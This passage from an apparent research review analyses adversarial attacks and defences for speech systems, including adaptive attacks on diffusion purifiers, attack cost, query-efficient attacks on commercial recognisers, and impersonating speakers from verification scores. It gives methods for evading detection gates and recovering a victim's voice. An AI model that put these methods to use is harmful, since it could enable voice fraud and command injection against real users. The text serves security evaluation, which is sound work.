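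All six purifiers appeared effective against the unaware attack. The adaptive attack broke PnP-Gaussian and plain noise, and PnP-Diff-2 performed best against it. PnP-Diff-2's lead of one percentage point over AudioPure is too small to rank them, because a slightly better attack on either could reverse the order. Adding a denoiser retrained for PnP-Diff's noise improved the sound quality but almost doubled the EER under adaptive attack.

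AudioPure and plain noise gave almost the same results on clean recordings and under the unaware attack. They also distorted the audio by almost the same amount, with a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.49 dB for AudioPure and 12.42 dB for noise, so one step of denoising removed hardly any of the noise. Yet the adaptive EER was four times as high for plain noise. If the two defences do nearly the same thing to a recording, examples that beat one should often beat the other. AudioPure's lower EER may therefore be due to gradient masking, with its network spoiling the gradient that the attack uses. Bai and colleagues could check this by running the examples they made for plain noise through AudioPure, but they report no such test.

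The attack also ran for only 50 steps, which was not enough even without a defence. On the undefended verifier, where the gradient is exact, the EER was 69.35% after 50 steps and 81.20% after 200. If the gradient's sign were random, 50 steps of one unit each would typically move a sample only about seven units from its starting point, well short of the limit of 30. Bai and colleagues do not mention averaging the gradient over several random draws per step, although MI-FGSM partly compensates because adding up earlier gradients averages out some of the noise. The 10.40% for AudioPure and 9.35% for PnP-Diff-2 are best read as lower bounds on the error that an attacker could cause.

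### When the purifier is removed

Most of the adaptive examples failed when the verifier received them without the purifier. Those made for PnP-Gaussian gave an EER of 1.20%, about the same as for clean recordings. An adaptive attack lowers the loss only at the purified recording g(x + δ), so δ need not work at x + δ.

Random noise with σ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 330 units, 11 times the largest change the attacker could make. The noise masks quiet details of the voice that help the verifier tell speakers apart, so the perturbation only has to outweigh the details that remain. Without the noise, the verifier can also use the quiet details, and the perturbation is too weak to outweigh all the details together.

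A learned purifier gives the attacker another weakness to exploit. PnP-Gaussian's noise depends on the recording and has almost nine times as much energy as the speech. By changing the purifier's prediction, a tiny δ may change this much larger signal, so the purifier would amplify the attack. Without the purifier, only δ remains. This can't fully explain which purifiers fail, because PnP-Diff-2 adds more noise than PnP-Diff and still held up slightly better.

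The exception was examples made for PnP-Diff, which worked better without the purifier than with it. PnP-Diff changes the recording less, so the attack probably found perturbations similar to those that fool the verifier without a purifier.

A defender could exploit this by scoring each recording with and without the purifier and rejecting it if the scores differ too much. Bai and colleagues found that PnP-Diff caught 96.6% of adversarial examples this way while wrongly flagging 1% of clean recordings. They tested it only on examples from an attacker unaware of the defence. An informed attacker would add a second term to the loss and look for a perturbation that works both with and without the purifier, as Hussain and colleagues did against WaveGuard.

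### Purifiers for fake-speech detectors

A fake-speech detector relies on faint traces left by speech synthesis, and a purifier can remove these traces along with the perturbation. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, published in October, try to avoid this by purifying strongly only when a recording looks suspicious. Their defence, DGAP, purifies every recording lightly and measures how far the detector's "genuine speech" score s falls:

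$$d(x) = s(x) - s(\hat{x}_{light})$$

If the drop exceeds a threshold set on ordinary recordings, DGAP strongly purifies the original and gives the result to the detector. Otherwise the detector receives the original.

The gate worked well against attackers who were unaware of it. It flagged 93% of adversarial examples made for the AASIST detector and 94% of those made for RawGAT-ST, another detector. Under PGD with a limit of 0.005 per sample, AASIST's EER was 61.92% without a defence, 9.17% when every recording was purified at one fixed strength, and 4.25% with DGAP.

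Kayhan and Yan's adaptive attack used the identity substitute (BPDA) for the whole defence and averaged over eight random draws (EOT) in each of 20 steps. The test used 120 fake and 120 genuine clips, and left out one purifier because it needed too much computation. The table gives the EER under attack in per cent.

| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.17 | 23.33 |
| Quantisation | 16.67 | 20.00 |
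| Band-pass filter | 23.33 | 14.17 |
| Randomised smoothing | 32.50 | 20.00 |
| Diffusion purification at fixed strength | 26.67 | 14.17 |
| DGAP | 25.00 | 13.33 |

DGAP's EER on AASIST was now 25%, higher than plain quantisation's. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP still had the lowest EER, but it beat the band-pass filter by 0.83 points, or one clip in 120. Its advantage was clearer on clean recordings, where its EER was 0% for AASIST and 0.83% for RawGAT-ST, compared with 2.50% and 4.17% for fixed-strength purification.

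The attack succeeded mainly by evading the gate. DGAP flagged only about a third of the adaptive examples, and Kayhan and Yan found that many had score drops just below the threshold. The unflagged examples reached the detector without strong purification, but many still failed to fool it, which suggests that staying below the threshold constrained the attack.

A stronger attack could probably do more. Hussain and colleagues also used the identity substitute to break quantisation in a speech recogniser, but they ran 5,000 steps. If quantisation comes out best after 20 steps, the attack may have stopped too early. RawGAT-ST is even harder to fool in so few steps. In the unaware tests, Kayhan and Yan needed 100 steps to fool it on 73% of attempts, even with no defence.

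Kayhan and Yan's attack also left the gate out of its gradient. The attack raised the final score, but the identity substitute contains no information about how to keep d(x) below the threshold, and more random draws can't supply it. An attacker could add the drop to the loss, or use the orthogonal method that Bryniarski and colleagues tested on image detectors. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might weaken the defence further.

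### When the speaker makes the perturbation

In voice cloning, the usual roles are reversed, because the speaker is the adaptive attacker and the cloner runs the defence. The speaker adds a small perturbation to a recording before publishing it, so that a cloning system produces a voice that doesn't sound like the speaker. Anyone who wants to clone the voice can purify the recording first, so a speaker who expects this has to make a perturbation that survives purification.

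Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested three kinds of protective perturbation against six voice-cloning systems. They measured how often a speaker verifier accepted the cloned voice as the real speaker, using only clips that at least one verifier had accepted when the cloner worked from clean audio. One of their two verifiers accepted about 10% of clones made from protected recordings, but 65% after the recordings were purified with AudioPure. A purifier designed for classifying speech commands therefore undid much of the protection.

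AudioPure leaves distortions that have little effect on a command recogniser but blur the speaker's voice. Fan and colleagues therefore add a second diffusion model, trained to turn purified speech back into clean speech and guided by the average spectrum of each speech sound. This guidance remains reliable because protective perturbations aim to change who seems to be speaking and mostly leave the words intact. With both models in use, the verifier accepted 82% of the clones.

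In these tests the speaker knew the cloning system but not the purifier. Fan and colleagues then gave the speaker full knowledge of both, for one kind of protection and one cloning system. The adaptive protection took 150 steps and used the identity substitute for both purification stages. They tested it with 1, 5, 10 and 15 random draws per step. With 15 draws, which required 2,250 runs of the purifier per recording, the verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones, compared with 94% for the same protection and cloning system without adaptation.

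Fan and colleagues conclude that averaging plays a limited role because the number of draws made little difference. That could also happen if the gradient is wrong in the same way on every draw, since averaging can't correct such an error. This kind of error is likely because the identity substitute ignores three denoising steps in the first stage and 30 in the second.

A second test used the adjoint method, which gives a more accurate gradient, but applied it only to the purifier's first stage. Fan and colleagues again found their purifier more robust than the alternatives, but the speaker had optimised the perturbation against the first stage alone, while the cloner used both stages. No test combined the complete purifier with an accurate gradient, so the results don't establish that an adaptive speaker would fail.

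In an appendix, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks have beaten diffusion purifiers for images. Memory is one obstacle to using those attacks on speech, because a six-second recording has 96,000 samples, whereas the small images in the comparison have about 1,000 pixels. Fan and colleagues suggest processing the audio in pieces, or computing gradients through a faster purifier with fewer steps.

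Even with better gradients, a speaker has to choose the perturbation before publishing, whereas an attacker on a speech system can study the defence and then send a new recording. A cloner can save the published recording and try any number of purifiers on it, including ones released years later. Protection that survives every purifier known today may therefore fail against a later one, and the speaker cannot change the copy that the cloner saved.

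## What efficiency means and why it is an open problem

Kayhan and Yan attacked their gated purifier for only 20 steps because each run of the defence is slow. A more efficient attack would have allowed a longer test. Attack efficiency is how much an attack achieves for the queries, computing time or audible distortion it requires. Researchers often report only one of these measures, and an attack can be efficient by one and inefficient by another.

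### Different kinds of cost

The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines efficiency broadly. Its definition covers the computation, time and other resources needed to make an adversarial example, as well as how quickly the attack extends to new recordings or models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines efficiency more narrowly, by the time needed to generate an example, and rates universality separately as a matter of practicality.

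Studies of speech attacks report at least five quantities that bear on efficiency:

- the number of queries to the target system
- the computing time for each example
- the preparation time, which the attacker spends once, for instance on training a universal perturbation
- the number of recordings that one perturbation covers
- the distortion needed for a given success rate

The owner of the target system can see, limit and charge for queries, but cannot see computation on the attacker's own machine. Wen and colleagues describe a defence that compares each query with earlier ones to detect the long series of similar recordings that an attack tends to produce. An attacker may therefore prefer a slower attack if it sends fewer queries.

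Preparation time is easy to hide or exaggerate. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) compares attacks by their real-time factor (RTF), which is processing time divided by the duration of the audio. For an attack that uses a universal perturbation, it includes the training time:

$$RTF = \frac{T_{train} + \sum_i T_{apply}^{(i)}}{\sum_i T_{audio}^{(i)}}$$

Suppose a universal perturbation takes an hour to train and almost no time to add to a recording. On 100 clips of ten seconds each, its RTF is 3.6. On 10,000 such clips it is 0.036, although the attack is the same. Reporting the training time and the time to add the perturbation separately avoids this problem.

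A universal perturbation may also cover many recordings but only one target. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) trained a new perturbation for each of three target commands. It cut the time for 1,000 training steps from 7 minutes 28 seconds to 2 minutes 2 seconds by computing gradients through the audio encoder alone. This shortens preparation, but the attacker has to repeat it for every new command.

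### When the rankings disagree

*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) reports the time per clip and success rate of several attacks on a classifier of short spoken commands. The last column of the table divides the time by the success rate.

| Attack | Seconds per clip | Targeted success | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.95 | 3.6% | 26 |
| PGD | 2.49 | 12.6% | 20 |
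| Carlini-Wagner | 13.27 | 66.2% | 20 |
| FAPG, a trained generator | 0.015 | 80.8% | 0.02 |

Of the three gradient attacks, FGSM takes the least time per clip but the most time per successful attack. PGD and Carlini-Wagner take the same time per successful attack, which makes them equally efficient only for an attacker who doesn't care which clips succeed. An attacker who needs a particular clip to succeed has a much better chance with Carlini-Wagner, since rerunning FGSM on the same clip produces the same failure.

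FAPG, a network that produces a perturbation in a single pass, appears to be the best on every measure if training time is ignored. Its time of 0.015 seconds per clip can't include training. If training took ten hours, Carlini-Wagner would finish sooner for jobs of fewer than about 2,700 clips. The same caution applies to the paper's new generator, which takes 0.0067 seconds per clip and is 1,980 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner when training is excluded.

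Speed can also come with louder noise. In Lan and colleagues' comparison of attacks on speaker recognition, the black-box attack FAKEBOB takes minutes per example and reaches 99% success at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.2 dB. AdvPulse, a universal white-box attack, needs no new optimisation for each recording and reaches 96.9%, but at 8.3 dB. AdvPulse's perturbation has about 15% as much energy as the speech, compared with 0.1% for FAKEBOB. Universality alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Another universal attack in the comparison reached about 97% at more than 44 dB, but it was tested only on digital files, while AdvPulse also had to work through a loudspeaker up to three metres away.

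Comparing attacks by generation time alone can favour one that fails, because more computing time can raise the success rate. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports an example that took 1.0 hour to generate and never produced the exact target phrase in ten playbacks. With a different setting, generation took 11.5 hours and the example worked in four of ten playbacks.

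### What an adaptive example costs

At every step of an iterative attack, the model has to process the current example again, as Abdullah and colleagues describe. An adaptive attack also runs the defence each time, and if the defence is random, it repeats the run for several draws. The total time is roughly

$$T \approx N \times k \times (t_g + t_f)$$

where N is the number of steps, k is the number of EOT draws, t_g is the time for one run of the defence, and t_f is the time for the model passes that go with it.

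Hussain and colleagues timed WaveGuard on an Intel Xeon processor, and their figures can be used in the formula. One recognition pass through DeepSpeech takes 2.540 seconds on average, so 5,000 steps without a defence take 12,700 seconds, or about 3.5 hours. With Mel inversion, each step needs two recognition passes, one on the original audio and one on the transformed audio, plus 0.569 seconds for the transformation. Each step then takes 5.649 seconds, and the total rises to about 7.8 hours. Most of the increase comes from the second recognition pass, while the transformation itself adds only 47 minutes.

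These figures cover forward passes only. The attacker must also compute gradients backwards through the network, which usually takes at least as long again, but graphics processors are much faster. An attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) takes 50 steps in about ten seconds on one graphics card, so 5,000 steps would take about 17 minutes. That attack targets different recognisers and uses a different method, so this is only a rough guide to how long WaveGuard's attack would take on modern hardware.

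Randomness would add much more time. If Mel inversion made random choices and the attacker averaged over ten draws, each step would still transcribe the original audio once, but it would transform and transcribe the other copy ten times. Each step would take 33.6 seconds, and the whole attack would take about 47 hours on the same processor.

The defender runs the defence once for each recording, while the attacker runs it N × k times. A delay that users can tolerate may therefore make a thorough test impractical, and a slow defence can look robust because nobody has attacked it for long enough. On a graphics card, Kayhan and Yan's purifier takes about 6 seconds for its light stage and another 42 seconds if it flags the recording for strong purification. Their adaptive attack ran it 160 times per clip. One after another, those runs take 16 minutes if the defence never flags the clip and 2.2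 hours if it always does. With 5,000 steps, as in the attack on WaveGuard, one clip would take about 3 to 22 days.

### Defences that go untested

Some developers have cited the slowness of adaptive attacks as a reason for not testing against them. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) presented *ADAGIO*, a tool that lets users attack a recording and then try to repair it with MP3 or AMR compression. They made 500 adversarial examples for DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepSpeech transcribed 92.45% of them as the target phrase without compression, and none with either kind. The test assumed an attacker unaware of the compression because, they wrote, an adaptive attack is "prohibitively slow and often does not converge".

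The zero therefore applies only to attackers unaware of the compression. Even against them, compression did not fully restore the spoken words. The word error rate under attack fell from 129% to 67% with AMR and 78% with MP3, both still above the undefended recogniser's 37% on clean recordings.

The computation may have been too slow for an interactive tool, which ran 100 steps while the user watched, but it was feasible for research. Three years later, Hussain and colleagues ran 5,000-step adaptive attacks on the same recogniser, though against different transformations. A faster computer would not necessarily have solved the second problem that Das and colleagues mention. In the WaveGuard experiments, the attack on linear predictive coding succeeded only with a better gradient. MP3 itself did badly in the adaptive test that Prescott and colleagues ran in 2026.

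More recently, Kayhan and Yan left a purifier called WavePurifier out of their adaptive test because it needs three diffusion passes each time it runs. To reduce computation further, they tested 120 fake clips instead of 600 and two detectors instead of three. They omitted Res-TSSDNet, the detector that their own defence had protected least well against attackers unaware of the defence.

They expected WavePurifier to behave like the fixed-strength purifier they did test, because WavePurifier had done slightly worse against unaware attacks on the same two detectors. Bai and colleagues' speaker verification results give reason to doubt this. In their tests, AudioPure and plain random noise did almost equally well against an unaware attack but differed more against an adaptive one, although a poor gradient may explain part of that difference.

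Computing time probably isn't the main reason why adaptive tests are missing elsewhere. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) lists adaptive attacks on existing defences as future work, without citing computing time as the obstacle. Two years later, Lan and colleagues found that only two of the seven defence studies they reviewed had tried such attacks. Some of these defences, such as smoothing the input, took little computing time. Faster attacks would help developers test slow defences, but developers would still need the expertise and motivation to do so.

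### Other reasons to want cheaper attacks

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples throughout training. With a ten-step attack, each training update needs about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one. An attack that takes ten seconds per recording would need more than 11 days on one graphics card to process 100,000 recordings once. But a faster attack helps only if it remains strong. Wu and colleagues' classifier, trained on ten-step attacks, was only partly protected against attacks with more steps.

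A fast attack can still come too late for live speech. One that waits for a five-second sentence to end and then computes for one second has an RTF of 0.2, but it can't alter the conversation as it happens. Even an instant optimiser can't fit a perturbation to words that nobody has spoken yet, so the attacker has to either prepare a perturbation that works whatever the speaker says or predict what comes next. Hussain and colleagues say that ordinary targeted attacks can't run in real time because they need a new optimisation for every recording, and they point to universal perturbations as the alternative.

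The cost of an attack also helps show how serious a threat it is. If a service charged one cent per query, an attack with 10,000 queries would cost $100. That might not deter someone trying to get into one valuable account, but it would make attacks on thousands of accounts expensive. Published costs are upper limits on what an attack has to cost, because they describe the best attack researchers have found so far. A defence that works mainly by making attacks expensive will get weaker as attacks and computers get faster.

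Some people use adversarial perturbations to protect themselves. Wen and colleagues describe VoiceBlock, which alters a user's outgoing speech in real time so that speaker recognition systems can't identify the voice. To protect calls on a phone, software like this would have to keep up with the conversation on a small processor without draining the battery. Doing this with perturbations that also survive purification is far from possible at present, since even the slow adaptive protection that Fan and colleagues tested mostly failed.

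A speaker who protects a recording before publishing it has more time than one on a live call, and could leave a computer running overnight. They could also use a remote server, but would then have to send it the unprotected recording. Efficiency therefore matters most for live calls and for people who don't want to share the original.

### What the surveys list as open

One open problem that Lan and colleagues listed in 2022 is making speaker recognition more robust without spending too much time on adversarial training. They say the training is slow because people have to label every adversarial example by hand. That seems doubtful, because adversarial training normally reuses the label of the original recording. It is more likely slow because the attack has to be run repeatedly to generate the examples.

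They also note that studies use such different settings and measures that nobody can compare their results directly, and they call for a common evaluation framework. None of the seven defence studies in their review discussed how long the defence takes to run. Without that running time, a reader can't estimate how long an adaptive attack on the defence would take.

Another gap was that none of the reviewed defence studies had tested against attacks based on signal processing, which exploit the way a system extracts features from sound instead of optimising a perturbation. Two such attacks took only seconds per example, but one of them produced audio that listeners hear as noise, so its speed came with less concealment.

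By 2025, the emphasis had moved to paid services. Wen and colleagues note that repeated calls to closed models can be expensive, and they suggest research into cheaper ways of generating attacks. They review several methods that already save time or queries, including one more than 400 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner and another that needs no queries, but say it remains unclear whether the savings hold across different models and environments. The speedup and the query count can't be compared, so the field still lacks a common measure, a problem Lan and colleagues described.

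Defenders face a time limit too. Wen and colleagues note that in live audio a large model can use most of the time available for a reply, which leaves little for filtering the input. Slow purifiers may be impractical for such systems even if they prove robust.

### The risk of helping attackers

Research that makes attacks more efficient can also help people who want to misuse them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their own survey carries this risk, but argue that the knowledge has to spread so that users can be warned about noises or background music that may hide an attack. This argument is weak when the perturbation is too quiet to notice, because a warning doesn't help users hear it. Developers can make better use of the information because they can change the system.

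A stronger reply is that slow attacks hinder testers more than attackers. A criminal may need only one working example, but a developer needs many to measure how often a defence fails. At WaveGuard's processor speeds, one adaptive example takes 7.8 hours, and a test on 100 clips takes almost 33 days. If attacks stay this slow, a determined attacker can still succeed while developers keep trusting defences that nobody has tested properly. This argument is weaker for mass fraud, where the attacker also needs many examples and faster methods help both sides.

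The balance also depends on whether attacks become faster or need fewer queries. Faster white-box attacks are especially useful to developers, who have the model's gradients and the defence's code. But Wen and colleagues observe that developers increasingly build on open models from third parties, and anyone can compute gradients through those parts. Methods that save queries mainly help outsiders, because developers can query their own systems as often as they like. Developers still need to know how few queries an attack needs, because a limit of 1,000 queries per account offers little protection against an attack that needs only 500.

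## Attacks that need fewer queries

A black-box attacker who receives scores can estimate the gradient one audio sample at a time. For sample i, the attacker raises the value by a small amount h, then lowers it by the same amount:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x+h\,e_i) - s(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here, s is the score, and e_i is a signal that equals 1 at sample i and 0 elsewhere. Each sample takes two queries. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so a single gradient takes 32,000 queries, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step. If 64 numbers were enough to describe the sound, a gradient would take 128 queries.

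Attackers can reduce the number of queries by changing all the values at once in random directions. Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method behind the speaker-recognition attack FAKEBOB, averages B random directions u_i, each weighted by how much it changes the score:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(s(z+\sigma u_i)-s(z)\big)\,u_i$$

The attacker can choose any number of directions B, but a small B gives a poor estimate when there are many values to search. If the score is nearly linear around z and z has n values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(B/(n+B)). With 50 directions, the cosine is 0.66 for 64 values but only 0.03 for the 48,000 samples in three seconds of audio, so a step based on the second estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

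Most speech recognisers return only a transcript, so the attacker can't see the effect of a change too small to alter it. Attacks on such systems usually start with a recording of the target command and move it towards harmless-sounding audio, keeping only changes that leave the transcript the same.

Early attacks on speech recognisers needed many queries. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists an attack by Taori and colleagues that took about 300,000 queries per example and succeeded about 40% of the time. Its successor, SGEA, cut the number to about 100,000 by estimating only selected parts of the gradient. Devil's Whisper needed about 1,500, but relied on confidence scores and a substitute model. Occam used only transcripts, and Fang and colleagues list it at 10,000 queries in one table and 30,000 in another.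 *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of 300,000 queries to one commercial service at about $1,200.

### Searching a smaller space

ALIF perturbs a speech synthesiser's internal representation instead of a waveform. The synthesiser turns the text of the target command into a vector for each letter, then turns these vectors into sound. Cheng and colleagues reason that a recogniser does roughly the reverse, so changes to the vectors should act on the information it uses to choose words. The attack adjusts the vectors to make the speech as different as possible from the normal version, and blurs the spectrogram to make the speech harder to understand. Ideally, a listener hears only stuttering while the recogniser still transcribes the command.

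ALIF needs fewer queries because the attacker computes every gradient on their own synthesiser and queries the target only to check whether it still transcribes the command correctly. Each run has at most 50 steps, and the attacker sends a query only after a step that increases the distortion.

With the best settings, ALIF succeeded in 95.8% of attempts to make four commercial recognisers output one of 12 short phrases. It took about 35 queries per example, which Cheng and colleagues calculate is 97.7% fewer than the 1,500 used by earlier attacks. A version that sent only one query, after the last step, succeeded about a third of the time.

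The figure of 35 queries is for one version of a phrase. Cheng and colleagues made ten versions of each phrase and kept the best one, so a phrase takes about 350 queries, which is 77% fewer than 1,500. ALIF also has an easier task than an attack such as Occam, because it only has to make the command hard for people to understand, while Occam has to make it sound like a chosen piece of harmless audio.

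The attack didn't always keep people from understanding the commands. In a test with 20 volunteers, the five native English speakers had a word error rate of 55% when transcribing them, and several of the reviewers found the samples easy to understand.

The examples were also sensitive to simple defences that the attack had not accounted for. Only 20% still worked after downsampling to 8 kHz, and 14% after filtering out frequencies below 500 Hz. Providers' model updates affected them less. After three months, 74% to 100% of the examples still worked, depending on the service.

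PhantomSound, another attack on recognisers, limits its search to short stretches of audio. It perturbs speech by phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the first sound in "bat" or "cat". An 80-millisecond phoneme has 1,280 samples, compared with 16,000 in a full second.

Kenansville, an older attack, needs neither a gradient nor a substitute model, but it is untargeted. It removes frequencies from the recording so that the recogniser makes mistakes while a person can still follow the speech. An attack that only has to decide how much to remove needs very few queries. If there were 1,000 possible settings and stronger removal always caused more errors, repeatedly halving the range would find the weakest effective setting in about ten queries. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023)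 lists Kenansville as an attack on seven models that works in digital files, over the air and over mobile phone networks.

### Transfer between recognisers

Transfer attacks can avoid queries altogether, but researchers long considered them a poor option for speech. Abdullah and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that adversarial examples rarely transferred between recognisers, even ones with the same architecture. The usual explanation is that the perturbation overfits the substitute model. Recognisers also differ more than image classifiers do.

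Transcripts make the problem worse because every part of the target phrase has to transfer. If a phrase has ten tokens and each independently has an 80% chance of transferring, the whole phrase transfers only 11% of the time. When Fang and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's attack on four commercial recognisers, none of the ten commands worked on any of them. An earlier transfer attack, TransAudio, succeeded about 30% of the time and could only change individual words in the original sentence.

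Fang and colleagues' own attack, ZQ-Attack, uses four substitute recognisers with different designs. Some rely on convolutional networks, which are good at picking up local patterns in sound, and others on transformers, which are better at relating distant parts of a recording. The attack has three stages:

1. A speech synthesiser speaks the target command. The attacker adds this audio to a piece of music or other sound, at the lowest volume at which all four substitutes still output the command.
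2. The attacker optimises the perturbation on the substitutes one after another, in a new random order each round. Each update also uses information from the substitutes that came before.
3. After each round, the attacker checks that the perturbation still works on all four.

The process takes about ten minutes on one graphics card. ZQ-Attack succeeded with all ten commands on four commercial recognisers, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB. It also succeeded with all ten on 16 open-source recognisers. The average success rate was 81% with one substitute and 99% with two. Using four substitutes instead of one also made the perturbation 5.4 dB quieter on average.

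The high success rate with one substitute suggests that variety among the models isn't the only reason the examples transfer. Another may be that the perturbation starts as real speech, and any good recogniser has learned to pick out quiet speech from background sound. Fang and colleagues found signs that more accurate recognisers were easier to fool, which fits this explanation. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ALIF, which worked best on the service that coped best with noise.

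If the perturbation contains recognisable speech, listeners should sometimes hear it. Fang and colleagues played their ZQ-Attack examples to 38 people. Through a loudspeaker, the listeners reported background speech in 15% of cases and worked out 4% of the commands after a second hearing. Through headphones, they reported speech in 46% of cases and worked out 23% of the commands. ZQ-Attack was still much harder to notice than Occam, whose commands listeners worked out 55% of the time through headphones.

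An attacker makes "zero-query" examples without querying the target system, but the attack may still take several attempts. Fang and colleagues count a command as successful if at least one example made for it works. For tests on two commercial voice assistants, they made ten examples per command and played each up to three times. All ten commands succeeded, but on average only 6.6 of the ten examples per command worked. An attacker who could use only one example, chosen at random, would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

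Four defences hardly affected ZQ-Attack on the commercial recognisers, although the attack was not adapted to any of them. Smoothing and downsampling left its average success rate at 95% or higher, and two detectors detected none of its adversarial examples. One was the transcript-comparing detector that Tramèr and colleagues had already beaten. The other, MVP-EARS, runs several recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts differ. It relies on adversarial examples transferring poorly between recognisers, so an example built to fool several at once defeats it.

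### Impersonating a speaker from similarity scores

Some speaker verification services give a black-box attacker more information by returning the similarity score as well as the decision. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (March 2026) use these scores to impersonate an enrolled person without any recording of that person's voice. Their attack synthesizes new speech rather than altering a recording, so it has no limit on distortion.

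A speech synthesiser that can imitate many speakers takes a vector describing the voice as one of its inputs. This vector contains far fewer numbers than a waveform, but a smaller search space alone isn't enough to make the search efficient. Two voices that are close together in the synthesiser's space may be far apart in the verifier's, so moving closer to the target voice in one space can have an unpredictable effect in the other.

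Hwang and colleagues therefore retrained an existing synthesiser, YourTTS, to act as the inverse of a speaker recognition model. The model F turns a recording a_i into an embedding, and the synthesiser turns the embedding back into speech, ã_i, always with the same words. Fixing the words makes it possible to train on recordings that have no transcripts. The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses over N recordings:

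$$L_{IC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(1-\langle F(a_i),F(\tilde a_i)\rangle\big), \qquad L_{SC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\langle F(a_i),F(a_j)\rangle - \langle F(\tilde a_i),F(\tilde a_j)\rangle\big|$$

The first loss makes each synthetic voice match the original speaker. The second preserves the similarities between different speakers, so that two voices rated as similar by the attacker's own model, F, are still rated as similar after synthesis. The second loss matters because the attacker trains with F and then attacks a different model. With the first loss alone, the success rate at a strict threshold was 99% or 100% on four verifiers but only 6% on the fifth. With both losses, it was 100% on all five.

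Hwang and colleagues attack a verifier by searching the inverse model's input with NES, using the verifier's scores. They compared this with the same search in the waveform and in the original YourTTS. The table averages results over the five open-source verifiers, with up to 50,000 queries per attack. The standard threshold gives the equal error rate.

| What the attacker searches | Queries, standard threshold | Success | Queries, strict threshold | Success |
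|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 | 100% |
| Original YourTTS | 4,400 | 97% | 11,000 | 73% |
| Inverse model | 300 | 100% | 800 | 100% |

The query counts include only successful attacks, so they make the original YourTTS look better than it was at the strict threshold. The inverse model needed less than a tenth of the queries of either alternative. The waveform search had no noise limit in this comparison, so removing FAKEBOB's distortion limit doesn't explain the saving. After Hwang and colleagues trained an inverse model on Chinese recordings, the method also succeeded every time against two verifiers trained on Chinese speech, with an average of 200 to 1,400 queries.

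### Recovering a voice from 50 scores

A second version of the attack uses exactly 50 queries. It treats each score as an equation about the victim's embedding. If the attacker's model F and the target verifier judge similarity in roughly the same way, the score for a recording v_i is approximately

$$s_i \approx \langle F(v_i),\,x\rangle$$

where x is the victim's embedding in the attacker's model. The attacker knows F(v_i) and s_i, so 50 recordings give 50 linear equations for x, which the attacker solves by least squares. As a small example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, and two recordings have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they score 0.6 and 0.8, the victim's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The inverse model then turns the recovered embedding into speech.

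The attacker picks recordings whose embeddings are almost at right angles to each other, so that each score adds new information and small errors don't grow much. Hwang and colleagues call this version non-adaptive because the attacker chooses all the recordings before seeing any scores. The term doesn't refer to adapting to a defence.

Success rates ranged from 62% to 92% across the five verifiers at the standard threshold, and from 17% to 60% at the strict one. When the original YourTTS replaced the inverse model, success rates were at most 16% at the standard threshold and 3% at the strict one.

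The recovered embeddings were inaccurate, with a cosine similarity to the true ones of about 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. Fifty equations can't determine a vector with many more than 50 entries, and the least-squares solution leaves out any part of the embedding that the 50 recordings don't measure. For an embedding of 512 numbers, a common size, 50 random directions would give a similarity of √(50/512), which is also about 0.31.

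Hwang and colleagues suggest that the inverse model corrects some of the error because it has learned to produce realistic voices, so it moves a distorted embedding towards a realistic one. When they rotated correct embeddings by 40 degrees in a separate test, the resulting speech's similarity to the original speaker fell only from 0.84 to 0.76. But a similarity of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, well beyond the range they tested, and they acknowledge they can't fully explain the effect.

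Hwang and colleagues also ran a small test with a fake-speech detector. It flagged 13% of the inverse model's recordings, 56% of those from the original YourTTS, and 8% of genuine speech. Retraining may have removed the traces of common synthesisers that the detector had learned to recognise. They caution that they tested only one detector in one configuration, and that a detector trained on such audio might do better. They didn't test systems that check for a live speaker.

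Hiding the scores would be a more direct defence, since both versions depend on them. Locking the account after a few failed attempts would also stop the attack early, because most of the 50 recordings come from people who sound nothing like the victim, and the verifier should reject them.

### When the account locks after a few failures

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner designed an attack for systems that allow few queries. They argue that a bank would return only an accept or a reject, demand an answer within seconds and stop accepting attempts after several failures, so attacks that need hundreds of queries would fail. Their attack starts with a cloned voice, which is often enough to fool a verifier, and applies fixed signal-processing steps to remove signs of synthesis that fake-speech detectors rely on. It involves no optimisation and takes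 about four seconds.

They tested 14 detectors and five verifiers and reported success rates of up to 99% within six attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 99% rate would mean that each one succeeded about 54% of the time. The attack did much worse against some combinations of detector and verifier. It succeeded only 15.55% of the time against one commercial verifier protected by the detector RawPC-Darts, according to Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025) in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*.

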